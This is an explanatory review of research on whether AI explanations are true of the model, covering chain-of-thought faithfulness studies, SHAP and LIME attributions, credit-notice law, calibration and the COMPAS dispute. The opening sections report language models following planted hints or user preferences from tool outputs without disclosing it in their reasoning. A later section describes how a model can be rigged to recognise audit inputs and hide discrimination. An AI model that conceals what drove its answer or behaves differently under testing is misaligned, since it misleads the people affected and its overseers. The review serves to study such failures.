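*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of cue. A cue influenced the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for every model. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the kind of cue, and was 53.9% for cues that encouraged the model to agree with the user.

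These rates depend partly on how the responses are classified. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, applied different methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rate ranged from 69.7% to 82.6%. A simple word search counts any mention of the professor, while a stricter judge counts only text that treats the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A five-point difference between two models in separate studies therefore means very little.

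### The working and the final answer

Most people who receive a decision see only the final answer, which usually reveals less than the model's written reasoning. In Young's keyword counts, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found the same pattern in three models. The cue was missing from 2% to 19% of the working and from 10% to 93% of the final responses, depending on the model and the type of cue. Some cues asserted an answer, and others were made-up medical findings. When the response didn't mention the cue, the model had still followed it in 61% to 88% of cases if it was an asserted answer, but in only 2% to 15% if it was a made-up finding. A doctor reading a response that doesn't mention a cue therefore can't tell whether the model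 followed one.

A cue may also come from a document that the system opens while it works. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also revealed the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as if the system had looked them up. Some prompts summarized the user's views, while others gave raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

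Gema and colleagues used a demanding standard. The working had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user, so a passing mention of the user's views didn't count. They then calculated how often a model followed the preference without recording that decision:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose working records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the decision appears in the working in 60% of those, the rate of unrecorded influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all cases. This rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher on all 15 models when the preference came from a tool. All the models also recorded their decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

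A hiring assistant that can read a company's files may find old emails in which a manager shows a preference for graduates of one university. It may then follow that preference and write reasons that refer only to the applicants' experience. An auditor who tests only cues typed into the prompt would probably trust those reasons too much.

### Telling models to disclose

An employer could instruct the model to report everything that influenced it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this with 11 models, using cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the cue in 20.7% of trials without special instructions, in 21.8% when told that somebody was monitoring their reasoning, and in 100% when told to look for hints and report them.

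The 20.7% isn't comparable with Young's figures, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the cue and answered correctly.

When Mehta used the instruction on questions that contained no hints, 68.2% of the replies still counted as reporting one. In a further experiment, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of trials in which the models chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests that looking for hints made them more prominent to the models.

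Mehta detected acknowledgements by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", and nobody checked the matches by hand. A reply such as "I notice no hints" could count as a false report, so the true rate of false reports may be well below 68.2%. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on this word search, but the conditions didn't use matched questions, so harder questions could account for some of the fall.

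Gema and colleagues tried a milder instruction, which told models to name the source of all relevant information and explain how it had shaped the answer. The difference in how well models recorded preferences from a tool and from the user narrowed for seven of the 15 models and widened for four. In four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became worse at recording preferences from the user, which an agency would mistake for progress if it looked only at the difference.

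Asking a model afterwards isn't reliable either. When asked, models in Mehta's study said they had noticed the cue in 99.4% of trials, but the question mentioned hints, which might have prompted a yes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting text into models' own reasoning changed their answers, but most models rarely acknowledged this when asked. Qwen3-235B disclosed the influence about 71% of the time when the inserted text was plausible, and almost never when it was extreme.

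### What a missing or mentioned cue establishes

If a cue changed the answer and the model's stated reasons don't mention it, those reasons are incomplete. Researchers disagree about whether they are also unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that no short text could list everything that happens inside a language model, so leaving something out doesn't make the rest false.

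Researchers tested three small models whose reasoning did not mention the cue in at least 80% of the relevant cases. In some of these cases, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The written reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers, even though it left out the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor cue rose to almost 90%. This suggests that a single short account omitted the cue for lack of space. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the cues were hidden in technical tags or in the layout of the examples, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

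Their reply is convincing as a point about what the test proves, but it doesn't help the person affected very much. An applicant who reads that she lost a job for lack of experience needs to know whether her name also counted. If it did, the reason she received may be true as far as it goes, and she still can't use it to challenge the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the more cautious view that nobody should treat written reasoning as ground truth unless a causal test supports it. For a decision about a job or a benefit, that seems the right standard. (Charts that divide a score among features need similar checks, though the methods differ.)

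A reason that mentions the cue can also be incomplete. Suppose a hiring system writes that it ranked an applicant first because a manager recommended her, and a test confirms that she would have come third without the recommendation. The stated reason is correct, but her fluent Spanish might also have raised her rank, and the text wouldn't show it. Each test covers only the influences that somebody thought to vary, and even Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search can't find a detail that its language model never proposes.

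A model may also mention an applicant's background only to deny that it matters. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' backgrounds much more openly than the other models did, and in its reasons for loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A loan officer can't confirm that by rereading the explanation, but could test it by changing the applicant's name and running the application again.

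## Whether an explanation by features is true of the model

A bar chart that divides a score among features can mislead people just as a written reason can. It is also harder to check than it looks, because most models don't record how much each feature contributed. Someone first has to define what counts as a contribution, and the most common definition comes from game theory.

### Dividing the credit for a score

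Suppose a bank's model gives each loan application a risk score, and one applicant has high debts and a short credit history. The score would be 0 with neither, 0.4 with the debts alone, and 0.2 with the short history alone. With both, it is 1.0. The separate effects add up to 0.6, so an explanation has to divide the other 0.4 between the two somehow.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it, and the same method divides a score among features. Add the features one at a time, note how much the score rises as each one arrives, do this for every possible order, and take the average:

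| Order | Added by the debts | Added by the short history |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Short history first | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These averages are called Shapley values. For any number of features n, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S, and |S| is the number of those features. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features the fraction is always ½, so the value for the debts is ½ × (0.4 − 0) + ½ × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.6.

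SHAP applies this formula to models. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so the French benefits model's 17 features give 131,072 sets, and Rotterdam's 315 give nearly 10⁹⁵. The software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets, or uses a shortcut that works for decision trees. LIME does not use the orders, but the weights in its linear formula depend on how much its altered copies of the file differ from the original, and someone has to choose that amount.

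Claimant A's bars of 2, 0 and 3 are exact Shapley values, because the city's rule only adds points, so each feature contributes the same amount whatever order the features are added in. The chart represents the rule accurately, but it doesn't justify counting an earlier investigation as 3 points.

### What a missing feature means

The term v(S) hides a decision. A model built for three features can't run on two, so the software has to fill the gap with something. A's chart fills it with zeros, which compares A with a blank file. Suppose the average claimant has one late form and one address change, and the city has investigated 20% of claimants before. Comparing A with that average gives a different chart:

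| | Compared with a blank file | Compared with the average claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0 | 3.6 |
| Late forms | +2 | 0 |
| Address changes | 0 | −1 |
| Earlier investigation | +3 | +2.4 |
| A's score | 5 | 5 |

Both columns are correct. The late form vanishes from the right-hand column because the average claimant has one too.

When features are correlated, the explanation also depends on how the software fills in missing values. For example, a model might give 1 to anyone the city has investigated and 0 to everyone else, without ever reading the address. Suppose half of all claimants live on one estate, and the city has investigated all of them and nobody else. A resident's score is then 0.5 above average. If the software fills in a missing investigation record from claimants at random, it attributes all of that 0.5 to the investigation and none to the address. If it uses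 only claimants with the same address, the address alone predicts the score, so the software attributes 0.25 to each feature.

An auditor who wants to know what the code reads should use the random filling, but a resident who suspects that the city is targeting the estate may learn more from the equal bars. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two approaches agree only when features are independent, and they want anyone who publishes an attribution to state which approach they used. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

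### Three tests that can disagree

When two explanations differ, researchers usually test them by changing the input and watching the score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three well-known tests:

- Sufficiency is the original score minus the score when the model gets only the cited features. Lower is better, because it means the cited features were enough.
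- Comprehensiveness is the original score minus the score when the model gets everything except the cited features. Higher is better, because it means the model needed them.
- Infidelity applies to explanations with numbers. The tester changes the input many times, uses the attributions to predict each change in the score, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.

Suppose a model sorts letters to a council and gives one letter a 0.9 probability of being a complaint. The letter contains "dreadful" and "furious". The score stays at 0.9 if either word is removed, but falls to 0.1 if both are.

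| Explanation | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Cites "dreadful" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Cites both words | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

An explanation that cites only one of the two words has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness. Infidelity depends on which words the tester removes. Removing one word at a time doesn't change the model's score, but the Shapley values predict a fall of 0.4 each time, so their infidelity is 0.16. An explanation that assigned zero to both words would have a perfect infidelity of 0. If the tester removes both words at once, the Shapley values predict the fall exactly, while the zeros miss it by 0.8.

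Shanklin and colleagues also built a model with four features, along with three explanations of one of its results. Each explanation came first on one of the three tests.

They say that tests of faithfulness differ in how they change the input, what response they count as a success, and how they combine the results, so they don't conclude that two of the tests must be wrong. The right choices depend on what people will use the explanation for. A highlighted word could mean that the model needed the word or that the word was enough, and nobody can check the highlighting's accuracy before settling which.

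This seems right, but it lets a developer run several tests and publish the one with the most flattering result. A buyer could prevent that by choosing the test and recording the reasons for the choice before seeing any results.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have to make these choices. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the regulation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The federal regulator confirmed in 2022 that this applies to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the requirement remains in force.

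Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to produce the notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It divides the difference between their raw scores among the factors using Shapley's method and names the factors with the largest shares.

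Shanklin and colleagues examine which parts of this procedure the law and its purposes support, and find good grounds for choosing a reference close to the approval line. The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and to show applicants where they fell short. One of the regulation's examples uses people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor. A notice based on that profile might list a weakness that many approved borrowers share.

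The law is less helpful when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the raw score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the raw score if this factor alone improves |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
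| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But if the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, correcting that error would help more than improving either listed factor, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it.

Ranking factors by the right-hand column doesn't work in every case. If a lender applied a penalty when either of two factors was bad, and both were, improving only one would change nothing, so the notice would list neither. The two words in the letter work the same way. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open. A lender that knew about the interaction could list both factors as a single reason, though the regulation doesn't require lenders to explain how factors combine.

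### Scrambled models and blanked-out pixels

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues published a simple check on attribution methods that explain image classifiers by highlighting pixels. They progressively replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, and they also trained models on random labels. A method that explains the model should give very different highlights after either change. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the check exposed methods whose highlights depended only on the image. A method that passes can still be inaccurate, because the check only tests whether its explanations depend on the model.

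Later tests tried to measure accuracy more directly. In the deletion test, the tester removes pixels in the order of importance that the explanation gives them. If the explanation is good, the model's score falls quickly. The tester has to replace the removed pixels with something, such as black, the average colour or random noise. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement used.

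They proved that this can happen even with a linear model, and the city's rule shows why. Take a claimant with one late form, worth 2 points, and four address changes, worth 4 in total. If the tester sets each feature to zero, the address changes matter more, because removing them takes off 4 points and removing the late form takes off 2. If the tester adds one to each feature, the late forms matter more, because another late form adds 2 points and another address change adds 1. The two tests therefore favour different explanations, even though anyone can read the rule.

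Picard and colleagues wanted a way to replace pixels that removes information but keeps the picture realistic, and none of the usual replacements did both. When a photograph full of black squares gets a low score, the model may have lost the information it needed or may simply be reacting to a strange picture. A related test, which starts from a blank picture and restores the important pixels first, ranked the explanation methods more consistently, but 80% of its score came from pictures quite unlike real ones. The researchers designed a replacement for each model that balanced the two aims better.

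Tests on tabular data are more encouraging, with some exceptions. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, checked SHAP and LIME on 16 models that predict Californian house prices and 27 that predict wine quality. They changed one feature at a time by a fixed amount. Changing the feature with the largest attribution moved the prediction more than changing the feature with the smallest in 94% of the housing cases, and in 74% (SHAP) or 80% (LIME) of the wine cases. With random attributions, this would happen in about half the cases.

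The ratings were less reliable for features at the bottom of the charts. On average, between 26% and 33% of the features that an explanation rated as irrelevant still noticeably shifted the prediction or the explanation. Spieker and colleagues caution that the methods may not be at fault, because every feature may matter a little, or a feature may matter only in combination with others. Either way, a caseworker can't conclude from a tiny bar for "neighbourhood" that the model makes no use of where people live.

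### Questions that SHAP cannot answer

Even an exact Shapley value may not show how the score would change if a feature changed. An applicant who sees a bar of +0.2 for income on an approval score will probably conclude that a higher income would raise the score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this conclusion can be as unreliable as a guess.

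Suppose a model uses only income, and an applicant earning £30,000 gets an approval score of 0.6. SHAP compares this with the average score of a reference group. If the group is one person on £10,000 who scores 0.2 and one on £60,000 who scores 0.6, the average is 0.4, so SHAP attributes +0.2 to income. Two versions of the model could agree on all these scores but differ at £32,000, where one gives 0.65 and the other 0.55. SHAP attributes +0.2 to income in both, because its calculation doesn't use the score at £32,000.

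The theorem generalises this example under three conditions:

- The attributions add up to the gap between the score and the reference group's average, and when a model merely adds up separate effects, each feature gets its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method often used for neural networks, both meet this condition.
- The reference group includes someone outside the range of values that the question is about.
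- The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any of the ways in question near the applicant, and differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but purely linear models don't.

Suppose someone uses only the attributions to decide whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the score. Let specificity be the chance of being right when the score would rise, and sensitivity the chance of being right when it would fall, each for the least favourable model. Then

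specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The same limit applies to judging whether a feature matters at all near this case. Researchers studying the entry rules for cancer trials had taken Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival, but the theorem shows that this inference is unsafe.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and asked both questions about real cases, because a guarantee for the least favourable model may be a poor guide to the models people actually train. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two methods based on the slope of the score sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. These results make it hard to argue that the problem is limited to the least favourable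 neural networks. The experiments didn't include decision trees, which many agencies use.

The alternative is to ask the model directly by changing the income and running it again, which is a counterfactual test. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs it takes to find out whether a feature matters. Let ε be the smallest change in the score that counts, δ the range of feature values to search, and L the steepest slope the score can have. After n runs at random points, the chance of detecting a feature that matters is at least

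1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

and a feature that has no effect never causes a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect a single feature 92% of the time. Searching ten features together takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

The guarantee doesn't cover decision trees, because their scores change in jumps rather than smoothly. But if a feature has few possible values, such as the number of late forms, an auditor can try every one.

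### Two correlated features and one top reason

A lender's model may take in both a borrower's income and the ratio of their debts to that income. The two are closely related, so a model can rely mainly on either one and predict defaults about equally well. Training usually involves some randomness, so retraining the same kind of model on the same data may reverse the order of the two features in a chart of feature importance.

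Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have three properties at once:

- It is faithful, so it puts income above the debt ratio whenever the model's attribution for income is larger.
- It is stable, so it stays the same whichever of the equally good models the lender happens to keep.
- It is complete, so it decides every pair and allows no ties.

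The proof is short, and a computer has checked it. Suppose income has the larger attribution in one model and the debt ratio has the larger one in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful for both.

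The theorem matters only where equally good models disagree about which of two features is more important. A pair is at risk when its features are both closely correlated and about equally important, so correlation alone isn't enough. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order in 48% of comparisons between models, while another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, did so in only 2%. In data from the lender Lending Club, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but kept their order, because age contributed about three times as much.

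Caraker and colleagues looked for such pairs in 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each and called a dataset unstable if any correlated pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 93% of the datasets with at least 20 features. One unstable pair is enough to make a dataset unstable, so these figures don't mean that most of a typical chart is unreliable. But a credit notice gives only a few reasons, and one swap can change them. In a simulation with 25 models and five related kinds of income, 43.2% of refused applicants got a different top reason depending on the model.

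A lender could make the chart repeatable by using the same random seed (the number that determines the random steps) every time it trains the model, but the chart would be just as arbitrary.

Caraker and colleagues instead recommend training many models and averaging their attributions. Features that are truly interchangeable end up with about the same average, and the chart reports a tie. With artificial data, 25 models were enough to bring swaps below 1%. To bring them down to 5% for a particular pair, the number of models needed is roughly

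M = 2.71 × (σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the average difference between the two features' attributions and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If Δ is only 0.15 of σ, this comes to about 120 models. The two tumour measurements are such a pair, and they still changed places about 30% of the time after averaging over 25 models.

Averaging requires extra computing and loses detail. A tie between salary and bonus gives an applicant less to act on than a single top reason, although it is more accurate if the order was arbitrary. In the simulation, averaging made every applicant's top reason stable, with ties among the income features in 12.3% of cases.

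Averaging attributions over 25 models raises a more serious difficulty for credit notices. The lender used one model to refuse the applicant, and the regulation requires the factors that were actually scored, but the average includes 24 models that had nothing to do with the decision. Caraker and colleagues consider the average defensible for these notices, but they also accept that someone who needs to understand one model should see its own attributions, with a warning about unstable pairs. That seems better for a refused applicant. The average is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which features predict default in general.

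### Explanations built to mislead

A developer can exploit this freedom to hide a model's faults. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues showed how a company could search for a short list of rules that looks fair but agrees with most of an unfair model's decisions, and then present the list as the explanation.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack and colleagues, shows another way an explanation can be false of the model. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial files that mix values from different sources, so the files often look unlike any real person's. A dishonest developer can add a component that recognises these files and has the model score them differently. Suppose a city's model scores real claims by neighbourhood but artificial ones by late forms. The chart will attribute the scores to late forms, although neighbourhood decides every real claim. The chart would probably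 pass a faithfulness test that uses similar artificial files. Pairs of realistic claims that differ only in neighbourhood would be much harder for the component to recognise as a test.

*Fairwashing* and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* deal with explanations of a model, while *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (2023) examines the reasons that individual people receive. It describes an explanation system built to defend a deliberately discriminatory model. When people couldn't compare their cases, the system could give most of them a justification that they could verify but that still hid the discrimination.

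Sharing every case was of limited help. The justifications often contradicted each other, but no obvious level of contradiction separated malicious justifications from honest ones that were too simple.

For example, suppose the city uses its honest rule and tells A, "We selected your claim because we have investigated you before." Another claimant with an earlier investigation, no late forms and no address changes scores 3 and gets no flag. Nobody lied, but anyone who compares the two files will see that an earlier investigation didn't get the second claimant flagged.

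A fuller reason would be easier to test. "We select anyone with an earlier investigation and at least one late form" is true of the city's rule, since those two facts already add up to 5 points. A single unflagged claimant with both would prove the statement false. But for a model with hundreds of features, a reason complete enough to test this way may be very long, and few people would read it.

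*How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* suggests that, to judge whether decisions are fair, figures for the whole system may be more useful than explanations. For each district, the city could publish how often it flags claimants with the same late forms, address changes and investigation record as A. Those figures would show whether it spares such claimants in wealthier districts.

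## What a calibrated score establishes about a group and about one person

Scores that match outcomes are calibrated, so about 30 of every 100 claims that a city labels "30% risk" should contain an error.

Suppose the city receives 10,000 claims, 300 of which contain an error, and flags 500:

| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 9,350 | 9,500 |
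| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 500 flagged claims, 150 (30%) contain errors, so a label of "30% risk" on every flagged claim is calibrated. The other 350 people flagged did nothing wrong, so a caseworker who treats the flag as a sign of guilt will be wrong about 70% of the people flagged.

The flag is still informative, because errors are ten times as common among flagged claims as among all claims. For an office that takes a claimant's distress into account, the threshold for a review is 25%, so a 30% chance of error is enough to justify one. It wouldn't justify stopping someone's payments, which does much more harm than a review when the claim is correct.

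The city can estimate the 150 errors it missed only if it also checks some unflagged claims at random.

### Calibration curves and the Brier score

Most models give many different scores, so analysts check them with a calibration curve. They sort the cases into bins, such as scores of 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot the share of each bin's cases that turned out positive against the bin's average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. Points below it mean the scores are too high.

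The expected calibration error reduces the calibration curve to one number, the average gap between scores and observed outcome rates, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. It depends on the choice of bins and the sample size. In a bin of only ten cases, a perfectly calibrated score of 30% will often produce two or four positives instead of three. A model can therefore look worse calibrated for a small minority group than for a large group when it isn't. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) designed a measure that reduces this bias in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*.

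A model can be perfectly calibrated and of little use. If 3% of the city's 10,000 claims contained errors, a model could label every claim "3% risk" and be right on average, but staff wouldn't know which claim to open first. Conversely, a model that gave 51% to every claim with an error and 49% to every other claim would rank them perfectly, although both percentages would be badly wrong.

The AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Labelling every claim 3% gives an AUC of 50%, no better than ranking them at random, while the city's flags give 73%.

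The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and ranking:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. A lower score is better. A claim given a 30% chance of error adds 0.49 to the sum of squared differences if it contains an error and 0.09 if it doesn't. Giving every claim a 3% chance produces a Brier score of 0.0291. Giving the flagged claims 30% and the rest 1.6%, their actual error rate, lowers the score to 0.0253.

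A Brier score means little without a baseline. When positives are rare, the score is low for almost any cautious model. Giving every claim the same label would achieve 0.0291, which might look excellent without that comparison.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated for the wrong target, such as cost in place of need.

### Groups hidden in an average

A score can be calibrated overall but wrong for every group it covers. Suppose the city's model gives each of 2,000 claims a 30% chance of containing an error, and half the claims come from self-employed people and half from employees. Errors turn up in 450 of the self-employed people's claims and 150 of the employees' claims. The overall error rate is 30%, as predicted, but the rate is 45% for self-employed people and 15% for employees. If the city reviews every claim that scores above 25%, it will review all the employees' claims, even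 though only 15% of them contain errors.

COMPAS, an American score that predicts rearrest, had a fault of this kind, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Among people it rated high risk, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. The vendor offered a separate test for women, but the Florida county that ProPublica studied didn't use it.

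The city could fix its scores by adding 15 points for the self-employed and subtracting 15 for employees. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends this idea to a long list of overlapping groups, such as women, people under 25, and women under 25. The software finds a group whose scores don't match its outcomes, shifts those scores, and repeats until the scores are close to the outcomes for every group on the list.

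Multicalibration works only for listed groups that are large enough for their rates to be measured. The list can't include every possible group, because any imperfect model is miscalibrated for the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong (Hu, 2024, *Does calibration mean what they say it means*). Two multicalibrated models can also give many of the same people very different scores (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023, *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*).

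### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about calibration and groups began in May 2016, when *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, when deciding whom to release before trial.

The article opened with two arrests for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8. A 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools, and who had served five years for armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. These two cases prove little, because even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, some high scorers will not reoffend and some low scorers will.

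The stronger evidence came from ProPublica's figures for thousands of defendants. It treated a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
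| Share of rearrested people caught | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It argued that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, and the precision figures support that claim.

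Both sides used the same data, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why both could be right about it. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, and when a score has similar precision for two groups with different base rates, its error rates for those groups must differ.

### Why the error rates conflict

The link takes three steps. Suppose a model scores N people with base rate p:

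1. The number of positive people it flags is N × p × the share of positives caught.
2. For each of them, it also flags (1 − precision) / precision people who are negative. With a precision of 0.6, that is two wrong flags for every three right ones.
3. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of negative people, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate.

N cancels out, which leaves

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × share of positives caught

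Take two groups of 1,000 people, with precision and the share caught both at 0.6:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Positive people | 500 | 200 |
| Positive people flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Negative people flagged | 200 | 80 |
| All negative people | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a negative person in Group 1 is four times as likely to get one as a negative person in Group 2. An agency could lower Group 1's false positive rate to 0.1 while keeping the same precision, but it would then catch only 15% of that group's positives, compared with 60% in Group 2.

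The COMPAS figures fit the formula. If white defendants had kept their own base rate but had the same precision and the same share of reoffenders caught as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%. So the difference in base rates is enough to produce most of the gap between the actual rates of 45% and 23%.

Calibrated scores can have equal error rates across groups in some cases, and Petersen and colleagues call it a misconception that the result rules this out. Calibration concerns every score, while precision concerns everyone above a threshold, so calibrated scores can have different precision in two groups, which leaves room for equal error rates. A model can also be calibrated in both groups and rank people equally well in each. But if the base rates differ, a model calibrated in both groups can't match the two groups' score distributions among positive people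 and also among negative people.

The higher false positive rate can still do harm, even if the formula accounts for it. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a flag a harsher penalty. If a court detained everyone flagged for ten extra days, then among defendants who would not be rearrested, Black defendants would spend an average of 4.5 extra days in jail and white defendants 2.3. If a flag instead brought help with housing or drug treatment, the same gap would mean that more Black defendants got help they didn't need.

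A judge interpreting a score needs it to be calibrated, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Both measures use arrests to determine who reoffended. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates overstate the difference between groups, and so do scores that match those rates.

### A new place or a corrected base rate

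Precision can change even when a model's error rates stay the same. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had built its dataset incorrectly, which raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates. With those rates held fixed, correcting the rearrest rate lowers overall precision from 61% to about 52%.

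A buyer therefore can't assume that a developer's percentages will hold for its own cases. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
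| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. That may be acceptable, since a doctor can check a patient quickly and untreated sepsis can kill. More seriously, the alert missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its AUC was 63%, well below the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported, and the researchers also found it poorly calibrated.

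Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first, according to the health news site STAT. Training on local data should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital still needs to check the retrained model on patients whose records weren't used to train it.

### Equally good models, different risks

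Switching to an equally good model can change the percentage given to one person as well as the order of a ranking. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) illustrates this with two models trained on artificial data. The models had almost the same accuracy and calibration error, and each case fell on the same side of 50% in both. Yet one model gave one case a risk of 9.3%, and the other gave it 40.0%. With a threshold of 25%, only the second model would flag that case.

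To find out how often this happens with real data, the researchers trained a logistic regression on each dataset and then searched for rivals. For each person, they retrained the model with the added requirement that it give that person a chosen risk, such as 10% or 80%. They kept the new model if its overall performance was nearly as good. They then measured two things:

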